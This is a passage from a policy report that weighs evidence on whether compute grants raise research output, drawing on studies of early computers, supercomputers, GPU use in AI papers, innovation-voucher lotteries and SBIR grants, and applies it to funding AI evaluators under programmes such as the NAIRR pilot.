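Aldighieri and Malpassi think the first computers helped so much because scientists already had many problems they knew how to solve but could not compute. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather with equations in 1922, but nobody could do the calculations fast enough to be useful until around 1950. Physicists likewise had the equations for plasmas long before they could solve them. Papers that used computers cited more old work that other researchers had neglected for years, which fits this account.

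They also estimated the gain in each subject separately, without comparing fields inside the same university. Publications rose by about 31% in subjects that had relied heavily on calculation and by about 17% in subjects that had hardly used it. The 17% looks too high to be the computer's effect. Ten years after installation, only about a tenth of the papers that Aldighieri and Malpassi could search mentioned a computer, and the share must have been even lower in subjects with little to calculate. Universities were probably growing for other reasons when their computers arrived. The 14-point difference between the two figures is close to the triple-difference estimate and is more reliable than either figure alone.

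The triple difference has its own weakness, which Aldighieri and Malpassi acknowledge. If a university bought a computer and also hired numerical analysts with new research money, the estimate would include the new staff's work as an effect of the computer. The method could also understate the computer's effect, because a computer that helped every department equally would appear to have had none.

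### Universities with their own supercomputers

Other researchers have compared universities that own a supercomputer with those that don't. Their methods are weaker, but they cover more recent machines.

Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, used survey data from 2005–06 to compare university departments in eight disciplines. They estimated each department's efficiency, which is its output as a share of the most it could have produced from the same inputs. A department with an efficiency of 0.5 could have doubled its output without more people. The inputs were the number of academics and the entrance-test scores of new graduate students, and the outputs were publications and doctorates.

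Departments with a supercomputer on campus were more efficient in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history. They were no more efficient in computer science, economics or English, and the results for biology were mixed. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), chemistry departments with a supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments with one were 35% more efficient.

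The advantage found in history is a reason for caution, because few historians in 2005 could have needed a supercomputer. Apon and colleagues included very different disciplines partly to check whether their findings were believable. Universities that own a supercomputer are perhaps richer or better run, which would also explain some of the advantage in chemistry. Apon and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causation.

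Computer science is the discipline closest to AI evaluation, but its lack of any advantage is less discouraging than it seems. The data come from before deep learning took off, when much of computer science needed little computing. They also show only whether a university had its own large machine, and computer scientists are presumably better than most at using one elsewhere.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010), examined how long the benefit of a machine lasts. It tracked which universities appeared on the Top 500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. An appearance was associated with about 60 more publications that year, compared with the university's own average. A year later the effect was 13 more publications, statistically indistinguishable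 from zero, and after two years it was 63 fewer.

The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* concludes that universities must keep investing because the returns from a one-off purchase fade quickly. That is plausible, since a campus machine needs replacing every three to five years. But the estimates offer little support for steady investment either. If a university stayed on the list every year, the three effects would apply together, giving it 60 + 13 − 63 = 10 more publications a year.

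The gain of 60 publications also comes suspiciously fast, in the same year. Researchers need time to learn a new machine, run their calculations, write up the results and get them through review. The timing suggests that universities bought supercomputers when their research was already expanding. The 2010 study corrects for the way funding and publications influence each other, but not for this possibility.

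In the most recent study of this kind, *Powering Innovation* (Evaluation Review, 2026), Wang, Huynh and Tang used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change at universities that gained access to a high-performance computing platform with the change at universities that did not. Access significantly improved what they call innovation efficiency, by an amount that varied with a university's region, ranking and type. The relationship was nonlinear and depended on how much good research and how many leading researchers a university already had.

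Part of the benefit came from attracting top researchers. That is a gain for the university but not necessarily for the country, because a scientist who moves to a better-equipped university stops producing papers at the old one. If a national programme equipped every university, this part of the effect would largely disappear.

Computing also requires staff to run the machines and help researchers use them. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) relates the output of five American research universities to their computing capacity and the pay of their computing support staff. Staff pay accounted for 39% of the variation in publications and machine capacity for 15%. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025) likewise found staff more important than machines in all its models.

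These are correlations, and they can be misleading. An extra $100,000 in support salaries was associated with about 135 more publications a year. One or two support engineers cannot have caused that many papers, so the figure must partly reflect that large, successful universities employ more of them. The finding that staff matter more than machines might still be right, and it fits reports by Brundage, the UK government and others of a shortage of skilled evaluators, but it needs a better test.

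### Where extra computing helps

All of these studies find that computing is associated with more research in at least some fields. The clear gains were mostly in fields that depend on heavy calculation, such as chemistry, physics and numerical analysis. Gains were usually smaller or absent where researchers had little to calculate.

To get computing time on XSEDE, a researcher needed a detailed plan and usually trial runs on the machine, and a committee had to agree that the project required the time. The 9% is therefore the effect of extra computing on people who had shown that they were ready to use it. Giving the same hours to researchers without working code would probably achieve much less. A funder of evaluators could copy this application process.

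Some evaluators are clearly in the same position as the XSEDE users. A group that has built a set of agent tests but has to stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens knows exactly what it would do with more computing time, much like the physicists who had equations they could not solve. Groups that mainly lack staff or model access are in a different position.

In both of the stronger studies, output rose proportionally less than computing. On XSEDE, 10% more time led to about 6% more papers. The first electronic computers were around a thousand times faster than the mechanical devices they replaced, but after ten years, publications in the physical sciences best suited to computing had risen by only about 15% relative to other subjects as a result. Doubling an evaluator's credits is therefore unlikely to double the number of useful assessments.

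The results of the two studies differ on quality. Citations per paper rose after the first computers arrived but showed no clear change, on average, with extra XSEDE time. This is probably because the first computers made important problems solvable for the first time, while a little more XSEDE time let researchers take on the next project on their list. For the same reason, an evaluator's first grant may be more valuable than its fifth.

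None of the studies compares computing time with cash of equal value, so they cannot show that computing time is the best thing to give. They also measure output by counting papers and citations, which are only a rough guide to the value of an assessment. One report that makes a company delay a release can be more valuable than ten papers on models that nobody uses any more.

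## Whether more GPUs make AI research better

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of extra GPUs on AI research. There is no AI equivalent of the XSEDE study, in which chance partly decided who got computing time. Researchers have mostly compared papers that used a lot of hardware with papers that used little, and the selection bias described earlier can distort such comparisons.

### The closest causal study

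*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) studied how company involvement affects AI research. Companies give researchers computing power, but also private data, engineers and new problems to work on. At the top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers.

Yue compared papers by the same person to separate the companies' contribution from the researchers' talent. Yue identified 3,965 researchers who worked at a university and a company at the same time, and who together wrote 77,847 papers. The papers they wrote with their company team received 12% to 44% more citations (weighted by field) than those they wrote with their university team. Most of the original gap therefore came from companies hiring researchers who were already more successful.

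The remaining 12% to 44% doesn't isolate the contribution of GPUs, because data and engineers probably account for part of it, and a researcher with two jobs may take the most promising ideas to the better-equipped team. But companies also steer researchers towards commercially useful topics, which may reduce citations, so their resources alone could contribute more than the net figure. Yue found larger gains at companies with more resources, but measured those resources by how many other papers each company published.

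### Measuring hardware

The largest study of hardware in published AI research is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026). It covers 13,921 papers on language processing from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs in each paper, after testing it on 400 papers that people had read. They then calculated:

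capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU

An Nvidia A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), so a paper that used eight of them scores 2,496. If a paper describes several set-ups, only the largest counts. The median rose from about 91 teraflops in 2020 to 1,248, or four A100s, in 2025.

This measures capability rather than use because it leaves out how long the machines ran. One team might use eight A100s for an hour and another for 30 days. Both papers would score 2,496, although the first team used 8 GPU-hours and the second 5,760. Chen and colleagues would have needed running times to measure use, but only 92 of the 240 papers they checked that mentioned GPUs gave any information of this kind, and not in a comparable form. A compute grant usually adds hours, so the study measures something slightly different from what a funder gives.

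The analysis leaves out API use. A team that spends $10,000 querying closed models may have no GPUs to report, and its paper then drops out of the analysis. Only 5,360 of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Leaving out API use is a serious gap when studying evaluators, since most of the expensive agent tests described earlier run through APIs.

### Much more hardware, slightly more citations

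Chen and colleagues ranked each year's papers by capability. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth had 84% to 90% of the reported capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

Papers with more hardware also had more citations, but with sharply diminishing returns. The shares imply that the average paper in the top fifth by hardware had 21 to 36 times as much hardware as the average paper below it, but only 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations.

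Some of that difference comes from topic, since papers on AI agents use more hardware than papers on grammar and may also attract more readers. The researchers therefore estimated an equation of this form:

citation percentile = β × log₁₀(capability) + topic effects + conference and year effects + team size + number of organisations + error

The percentile ranks a paper against others on the same topic in the same year. The estimate of β is 3.5 points, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 5.8. A paper with ten times the capability would rank at about the 53.5th percentile instead of the 50th. Few grants multiply a group's hardware by ten. Doubling it would be associated with a rise of only about one point (3.5 × log₁₀ 2).

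Adding hardware to the equation explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation percentiles. Nobody could predict a paper's success from its GPUs, but GPUs may still have a worthwhile effect, because citations depend on so many things that even an important one may explain little of the variation.

The size of the association also depends on the measure. When papers were measured by raw citation counts, ten times the capability was associated with 61% more citations, or about 15% more per doubling. With a different percentile ranking, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A few very highly cited papers strongly affect results based on raw counts, while in a percentile ranking the step from 98th to 99th counts the same as any other. Hardware may therefore matter most for rare, very successful papers. Yue found a similar pattern, in which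 company involvement raised citations by 7% near the bottom of the distribution and 16% near the top.

### What authors leave out

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The papers came from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and included some that were rejected by or withdrawn from one conference. The study also surveyed 229 first authors about their computing resources.

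Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations. Total computing throughput, measured in teraflops, had a stronger correlation, which suggests that the speed of chips matters more than their number. But Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs predicted citations and awards more consistently than having a newer generation of chip did. Their analysis adjusts for topic and year, while Hao and colleagues report simple correlations, so the evidence for preferring newer chips is weak.

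The survey is more useful because it shows how unreliable the published figures are. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number its author gave in the survey. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% fewer. Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the final paper. If these errors are roughly random, they make the link between hardware and citations look weaker than it is.

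Most of these projects were also small. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, though a few very large projects raised the average to 46. A university group can do publishable work on foundation models with fairly ordinary equipment, at least when it doesn't have to train one from scratch.

### Why the correlations can mislead in both directions

A correlation between hardware and citations will overstate the effect of a grant if strong groups attract hardware. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, experience and institutional standing, the estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7 in the papers with enough data. Those adjustments can't capture everything that makes a group good. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* has the same problem. It reports that papers combining the two technologies were five times as likely as conventional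 work to be among the most cited. Yue's 202% gap shrank by at least three-quarters in a comparison of papers by the same people, and the fivefold gap might do the same.

The correlation can also understate the effect, because a study that nobody could afford to start produces no paper to count. Suppose two equally good groups each have ten ideas, five of which need a large machine that only one group has. That group publishes ten papers and the other publishes five, and every paper gets 20 citations. Because citations per paper are equal, a study like Chen's would show no effect of hardware, even though the machine doubled the first group's output.

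Peer review may hide more of the effect. If a paper with few experiments needs a better idea to get into a leading conference, the accepted papers that used little hardware will be unusually good, and comparing only accepted papers will make hardware look less useful than it is. Some reviewers may instead be more lenient toward papers that used little hardware. COLM, a conference on language models, asks its reviewers to remember that most researchers have no access to large-scale computing. Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected papers at another conference, ICLR, and found that the rejected ones used less hardware on average, though the two distributions were very similar.

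Studies that never begin are hard to count. Besiroglu and colleagues documented that academics play a shrinking role in compute-heavy research, as one would expect if they were giving up on such projects. But Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found more concern about talent and data than about computing. In a report on AI researchers' constraints, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found that researchers rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing. These were AI researchers in general, and people who want to run long agent tests might answer differently.

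US export controls on advanced chips could provide a better test. According to Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science*, the controls would hit Chinese civilian AI researchers first. An economist could compare groups that relied on the restricted chips with groups that did not, before and after the controls. No such study seems to exist yet, and it may be more difficult than it appears. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 30% of papers involving China were in their year's top fifth by hardware, the highest share of any country. The leading Chinese groups may never have run short of chips, or their partners abroad may have had the machines.

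Selection bias mostly inflates the apparent effect of more GPUs on each paper's success, while missing studies mostly hide the effect on how many projects exist. A grant may therefore do little for a typical paper's citations but still let a group run a test it would otherwise have dropped, which is more important for evaluators.

### What papers and citations miss

Citation counts can be an especially misleading measure of evaluation research. Researchers cite a benchmark whenever they use it, even if it has never revealed an important problem. A report on a fault in one version of a model may get few citations because the developer fixed the fault within a week, even though that is the best outcome the evaluator could have hoped for.

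Paper counts also understate firms' work. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that AI researchers who move to industry publish less but patent more. A for-profit evaluator whose reports are mostly confidential would likewise seem unproductive if judged by its publications.

Funders often ask about publications because recipients can easily list them. NVIDIA, for example, asks recipients of its academic grants to report publications, presentations, and releases of code and data, and warns that failing to do so will affect later awards. Funders of evaluators could attach the same condition to more useful information:

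| Outcome | What to count | Existing records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt coverage | New models with an independent result within 30 days of release | Release announcements, leaderboards and dated reports | Rewards quick, shallow tests |
| Claims checked | Developers' results that an outsider has rerun, whether or not the rerun agreed | System cards and evaluators' reports | Outsiders cannot rerun private tests |
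| Confirmed flaws | Separate faults that the developer reproduced or fixed | Some public reports, but mostly private messages | The developer can refuse to confirm |
| Survival | Recipients that finish an assessment in the second year after the grant ends | Lists of recipients and their later reports | Other funding may explain it |

Prompt coverage is the easiest measure to count today, and computing probably affects it most directly. Suppose developers release ten important models in a year and a funder cares about five tests, making 50 model-test combinations (again, the figures are invented). If independent evaluators published results for 15 combinations within 30 days of a model's release before the grants, and for 30 combinations after the grants, prompt coverage rose from 30% to 60%. The funder should fix the tests, the number of runs and the token budget in advance, or evaluators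 could raise the figure by cutting every attempt short.

Counting checked claims would take some manual work. A researcher could start with the about 350 internal evaluations found in the mapping of 75 system cards mentioned earlier, and look for outside reruns of each. Reruns that agree with the developer should count as much as those that don't, because readers need to know which claims have held up, and a funder that rewarded only contradictions would give evaluators a reason to look for disagreement.

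Recipients' survival is easy to check if the funder publishes a list of them. A recipient should count as surviving only if it still assesses AI systems, because a firm can stay in business by selling something else. A university group might disband because its students graduated and went to work for other evaluators, which would hardly be a failure.

Confirmed flaws are closest to what the public wants from evaluators, but no complete public record of them exists. Public lists of software vulnerabilities include security bugs but are poorly suited to faults such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Funders could create the record by requiring each recipient to keep a dated log of the faults it reported, the developer's reply and whether a later version still had the fault. If the developer did not answer, a second evaluator could try to reproduce the problem. The log should group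 near-identical faults so that rewordings of one jailbreak are not counted as separate discoveries. It should also include careful tests that found nothing, because otherwise evaluators would have a reason to avoid the models most likely to be safe.

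## Whether grants to firms add work or replace private spending

A university group that fails to get a grant may have to drop its test, but a firm can often raise money from investors or charge its customers instead. A compute grant to a firm is therefore more likely to pay for something it would have bought anyway. Economists have studied this problem in other industries, and two studies are especially useful because officials awarded the subsidies by lottery.

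### Why fund firms at all

Firms have much of the skill that testing needs. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that public agencies tend to avoid risky spending, while start-ups take risks on narrow specialities and attract people skilled in them. Thurnherr and colleagues also want many separate evaluators, so that a budget cut at one government institute doesn't stop the work.

Governments already depend on firms to test AI. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and suppliers. Some intelligence organisations test AI in-house, mostly because they started before there was much of a market. But the armed forces are short of technical staff, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to the forces. The police went to the National Physical Laboratory to have live facial recognition tested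 for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

A firm can also sell the same test to several customers, and this income can sustain it after a grant ends. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that for two to four years governments cover some of the cost of entering the field, and then concentrate on oversight.

The same features are also arguments against funding firms. A firm with paying customers may already have a computing budget. If it can sell a test repeatedly, it has a reason to keep the questions and methods secret, so the public may pay for work it never sees. Its customers may also be the AI companies whose models it assesses. A grant could make the firm a little less dependent on them, but $100,000 would make little difference to a firm that earns $2 million a year from developers.

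A funder can ask a firm about secrecy and customers before signing an agreement. Finding out what the firm would have bought without the grant is much harder, and the firm has a strong incentive to say it would have bought nothing.

### Two voucher lotteries

In September 2004 the Dutch government offered small and medium-sized firms 100 vouchers, each worth €7,500, to spend on research by universities and other public institutes. On the first day 1,044 firms applied, so officials drew lots. Because the winners were chosen at random, the losers show what the winners would have done without a voucher.

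Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006) interviewed 313 of the applicants by telephone for *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* Of the 71 winners, 62 (87%) commissioned research in the last three months of 2004, compared with 20 of the 242 losers (8%). So of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have happened in those months, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused.

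A British trial a few years later had almost the same result. In the trial, reported in *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013), the innovation charity Nesta awarded 150 vouchers by lottery to small firms around Manchester. Each voucher paid £4,000 towards design, video or other creative services from a new supplier, and the firm had to add at least £1,000. Among the firms in the first survey, 144 of 150 winners (96%) went ahead with their projects, as did 36 of 301 losers (12%). *Creative Credits* calls this an increase of 84 per cent, but it is an increase of 84 percentage points, which means winners were eight times as likely to go ahead.

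For every 100 Dutch vouchers, the government paid for about 87 projects at €7,500 each, 79 of which would not have happened otherwise. The public cost was therefore about €8,300 per additional project. In Manchester it was about £4,600. Crowding out raised the cost of an additional project only 10% to 14% above the face value of a voucher.

Both calculations count only projects that firms started within a few months. Fifteen of the firms interviewed in Manchester said the voucher had brought their project forward, and Cornet and colleagues found signs that a few Dutch projects would have happened later anyway. The additional share would therefore be lower if measured over several years.

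The benefits in Manchester faded quickly. Six months after the projects ended, 72% of winners had recently introduced a new product or service, compared with 56% of losers. Six months later the figures were 71% and 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Winners were also no more likely to hire creative businesses again, and many had treated the project as a one-off purchase.

The results for Dutch innovation vouchers are harder to interpret. *The effectiveness of the innovation voucher 2004 and 2005* (Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen, 2007) found that winners did not work with public institutes more often over the next year and a half, although half of the 2004 winners did not respond. *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020) matched applicants to official business records up to 2016 and found that winners were 4% more likely to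 have survived, spent 12% more hours on research and development, and provided 12% more employment. Both findings could be right, because a firm that has learned the value of research may do more of it in-house without going back to a university.

Still, a 12% increase in employment is a large effect for a €7,500 voucher. The average applicant in 2004 had about 20 employees, so the effect would be roughly two extra jobs per voucher 12 years later. Innovation Growth Lab advises caution about firms that closed. For example, if vouchers kept some weak firms alive, the surviving winners and losers would no longer be similar groups. Roelandt and van der Wiel also worked for the ministry responsible for the vouchers. They found no significant effect on productivity.

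The additional share was so high largely because the vouchers paid for research that firms rarely bought on their own. More than half of the Dutch firms interviewed had never commissioned research from a public institute, most often because they thought it too expensive, which left little private spending for the vouchers to replace. Evaluators, however, buy computing regularly, so these trials don't justify expecting eight in ten compute grants to firms to be additional.

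### Grants to energy start-ups

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme gives larger sums to firms whose main work is research, so its recipients look more like evaluators. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied applications that more than 4,500 firms made between 1995 and 2013. Firms first applied for a Phase 1 grant of up to $150,000 to show that an idea could work. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million.

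Officials chose winners by ranking the firms in each competition, not by lottery, and they ranked them without knowing how many would win. An average competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. If two firms won, Howell could compare the firm ranked second with the firm ranked third, which was probably about as good but got nothing. Several checks support this method, which is called a regression discontinuity design. For instance, firms just above and below the cut-off had similar patenting records before the award.

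Phase 1 winners later had about 2.5 times as many patents, weighted by later citations, as they would have had otherwise. (Howell's summary calls this an increase of 250%, but the coefficient of 0.93 implies about 150%, since e^0.93 is 2.5.) The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and another version gives an effect of about 30%. Winners also had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue, relative to the year before they applied. About half of the gain in employment came within two years. An earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that an award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

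The youngest firms gained by far the most:

| Firms | Patents in the next three years, compared with no grant |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years old | 12 times as many |
| More than 2 years old | 1.75 times as many (could be chance) |
| Up to 9 years old | 4.5 times as many |
| 10 years or older | 0.6 times as many (could be chance) |
| No earlier patents | 3.3 times as many |
| At least one earlier patent | 2.7 times as many |

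The effect on employment was also larger for small and young firms. The effect of an award on patents fell by about 20% with each earlier award the firm had won from the department. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER overview of this research, Howell concludes that the early grants did not crowd out private money on average, but that awards to larger firms that win many of them seem to.

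The larger Phase 2 grants roughly doubled patents but had no measurable effect on employment, payroll or revenue. Howell had too few applicants to use the ranking method here, so this evidence is weaker. But if officials picked the better firms, as one would expect, her comparison should have overstated the grants' benefits. One reason for the poor result may be that 37% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and many of those had already found private investors.

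Howell's study is good evidence against complete crowding out among young firms. If the grants had only replaced the firms' own spending, the firms would probably not have hired more people and filed more patents. Unlike the lotteries, the study does not give an additional share, because Howell could not see how firms spent their grants.

The gains seem to come from the money and not from the prestige of winning. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found stronger effects in firms that were short of finance and thought that official approval probably did not explain them. Santoleri, in *The effects of R&D grants*, tested this directly in a European scheme and found that firms that received a "quality stamp" without funding did not improve. *The long-term effects of R&D subsidies on firm performance* (Reshid, Svensson and Steinbach, 2025) studied Swedish applicants to another European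 programme and also found that grants raised turnover, employment and the number of scientific and technical workers. But approval may help an evaluator more than an energy firm, because buyers find the quality of AI assessments hard to judge.

A firm's freedom to choose what it proposes may also matter. Howell's overview describes US Air Force competitions in which firms either answered a narrowly specified request or proposed any technology they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. An agency that pays firms only to run its own list of benchmarks might similarly miss faults it has not thought of.

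### Cloud credits and subsidised GPUs

There is much less evidence on computing subsidies for firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of two competing firms that adapt an AI model with their own data. It defines the cost-effectiveness of a compute subsidy as the gain to consumers minus public spending. The subsidy makes it cheaper to train on more data, which improves the firms' products. But if preparing data is expensive, firms will not use much more of it however cheap computing gets, so the subsidy achieves less.

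Evaluators have a similar cost in writing test questions and checking answers. Suppose a test needs $10,000 of computing and $40,000 of staff time. A subsidy for half the computing makes the test only 10% cheaper. If the test instead needed $40,000 of computing and $10,000 of staff time, the same subsidy would make it 40% cheaper and would probably lead the firm to run many more tests. Compute grants therefore suit firms that have already built a test and need to run it on many models.

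Several Chinese cities subsidise computing for firms. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers that cover up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power. According to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), such vouchers are usually enough for a start-up to train a small specialised model or offset the cost of running one, but not to train a large general-purpose model. That limit would hardly affect evaluators, who mostly run models that others have trained. But firms must still pay at least 70% of the rental cost, so the vouchers are most useful to firms that could already afford most of the bill. Those firms are also the most likely to have bought the computing anyway.

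Start-ups can often get free computing from cloud companies too. Amazon says in *How AWS Activate program works* that it gave start-ups $6 billion in credits in the programme's first ten years. More than 280,000 start-ups used the programme, receiving an average of about $21,000 each. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers up to $200,000 in credits to young firms that have links to an approved investor or accelerator and have not yet raised a Series B, usually their second large round of venture capital. The maximum is five times the cost of the whole HAL study. A public grant to an evaluator with such backing might replace Amazon's credits rather than the evaluator's own spending. An evaluator without investors would find it harder to get that much.

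Cheaper computing might also change how many evaluators start up. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when technology made it cheaper to start a business, investors gave small sums to more firms and abandoned more of them after early results. If compute grants had the same effect, more firms would try new kinds of test and more would close. A funder could count that as a success, provided the firms that close leave their tests for others to use.

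### Which evaluators resemble the firms that gained

A two-year-old testing firm with few customers and no large investor is in much the same position as the energy start-ups that gained most. It may have a good idea for a test that it can't afford to run, and investors may find its work hard to judge. A large consultancy like Accenture would not change its plans for $100,000 of credits. An established testing firm with regular fees from developers is between the two, but probably closer to Accenture, because it can include the cost of computing in its price.

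Even for young firms, the energy grants are an imperfect comparison because they were cash. Howell's overview reports that small firms used the money partly to pay employees. Compute credits can't pay employees, although they may free some of the firm's own money for salaries, as in the earlier example of the nonprofit with one engineer.

Firm growth is also a better measure of success for energy grants than for grants to evaluators. An energy firm's growth can count as success because customers benefit from better products. An evaluator could grow just as fast by selling confidential reports to AI companies, and the public would learn nothing about the models. Howell's revenue and employment figures are therefore evidence that grants help firms, but not that they would lead evaluators to publish their assessments.

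The older studies may understate the value of a grant to an evaluator, because an evaluator may benefit more from starting early. A Dutch firm that commissioned its research six months early gained only a little time, but an evaluator that runs a test six months early may cover a model while people are still deciding whether to use it. Six months later, the developer may have replaced the model.

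### What an additional test costs

Suppose a new firm and an established firm each receive a $100,000 compute grant, enough for ten tests at $10,000 each. The test price is roughly that of one PaperBench run, and the other details are invented. The new firm would not have bought any of this computing without the grant. The established firm had already budgeted $80,000 for it and now spends that money on something else.

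| | New firm | Established firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without the grant | 0 | 8 |
| Tests with the grant | 10 | 10 |
| Additional tests | 10 | 2 |
| Public cost per additional test | $10,000 | $50,000 |

In general, if a firm would have bought a share *s* of the computing anyway:

public cost per additional test = computing cost per test ÷ (1 − *s*)

The cost of each additional test rises slowly at first and then steeply as firms would have paid for a larger share of the funded tests themselves. An additional test costs about $11,000 when that share is 10%, $20,000 when it is 50%, and $200,000 when it is 95%. A funder can therefore tolerate a little crowding out but should try hard to avoid the worst cases.

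The funder may not need to identify every firm correctly. If half its grants go to each type, every $200,000 buys 12 additional tests, at about $16,700 each. That is well below $30,000, the average of the two costs in the table, because the new firms supply most of the additional tests.

The gap between the firms also depends on how they use their savings and credits. If the established firm spends $20,000 of its savings on two more tests, it runs four additional tests in total and the cost falls to $25,000 each. The new firm may do worse than the table suggests, since a firm that would have bought no computing may also lack the staff to use it. If it had only enough staff for five tests, it would leave half its credits unused, and each additional test would cost $20,000 unless the funder could take back the unused credits.

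These figures count every test a firm runs, whether or not it publishes the results. If the new firm keeps its ten results secret, the public has paid $100,000 for results it cannot read. If the established firm would have kept its eight planned tests secret but publishes all ten as a condition of the grant, the public gets ten results it would not otherwise have seen, at $10,000 each.

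## What public compute programmes have given evaluators so far

No government seems to have set up a compute programme specifically for AI evaluators. Evaluators can apply to general programmes for researchers and start-ups, where they compete with people who want to discover drugs or train new models. The United States and the United Kingdom both run large programmes of this kind. The UK also offers cash grants for AI safety research, and recipients can spend some of the money on computing.

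### The American pilot and its successor

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), according to the NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024 and outlasted the order. It was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the NSF is turning it into a permanent part of its research infrastructure.

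Evaluators were among the NAIRR Pilot's first priorities. Its first call for proposals, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI and listed testing and evaluating AI systems first among its examples. Later calls gave this less emphasis. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists 13 focus areas for the call that opened in May 2024. One covered AI safety, reliability, security and privacy together, while others included cancer treatment and farming. By September 2025, "interpretability, security and trust" shared one of six focus areas with scientific discovery, according to Michael and Middelkoop's *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025), which still gives benchmarking existing models as an example of a suitable project.

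The amount of computing available has also changed a lot. CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, and that AI projects could use them for about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one computer in a cluster and often holds several GPUs). But 87.5% of that capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. A year later, Michael and Middelkoop listed federally funded machines that included about 1,360 H100-generation processors.

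In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with a partner in Texas (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The Operations Center will operate the national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users, according to the NSF's announcement. The award cannot pay for research or new machines (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*).

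The staff and the portal therefore have secure funding, but the computing still depends on what federal agencies and companies contribute. UIDP, which brings universities and companies together, put industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year, compared with the $30 million the NSF had invested. Companies can withdraw these contributions. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

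### Who can apply

Researchers at American universities, nonprofits and public bodies can apply to the NAIRR Pilot, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Firms can apply if they are start-ups or small businesses with federal grants. Michael and Middelkoop say that other commercial organisations may be eligible in some cases. A nonprofit like METR could apply, but a new testing firm would usually need to win a federal grant first. This excludes many of the young firms whose output a compute grant would probably increase most.

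NAIRR gives successful applicants computing and related services but no money for the research itself, which must already be funded. Recipients must share their results openly, so a firm cannot use NAIRR time for confidential reports to AI companies. This requirement addresses one of the main objections to subsidising firms.

Michael and Middelkoop describe two main kinds of allocation for research:

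| | Start-up allocation | Full allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning to use a machine, testing code, small benchmarks | A complete research project |
| Application | Online form and an optional one-page document | Proposal of up to three pages |
| Decision | Within two weeks | Within three months |
| Length | Up to three months | Up to 12 months |
| Resources | One, with a cap on the amount | One or more, with no fixed limit |

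An evaluator who applies for a full allocation on the day a developer releases a model may wait three months for a decision, and then up to three more weeks for an account. By then the developer may have replaced the model. A start-up allocation (for starting a project, not a company) is fast enough, but its cap probably rules out large tests.

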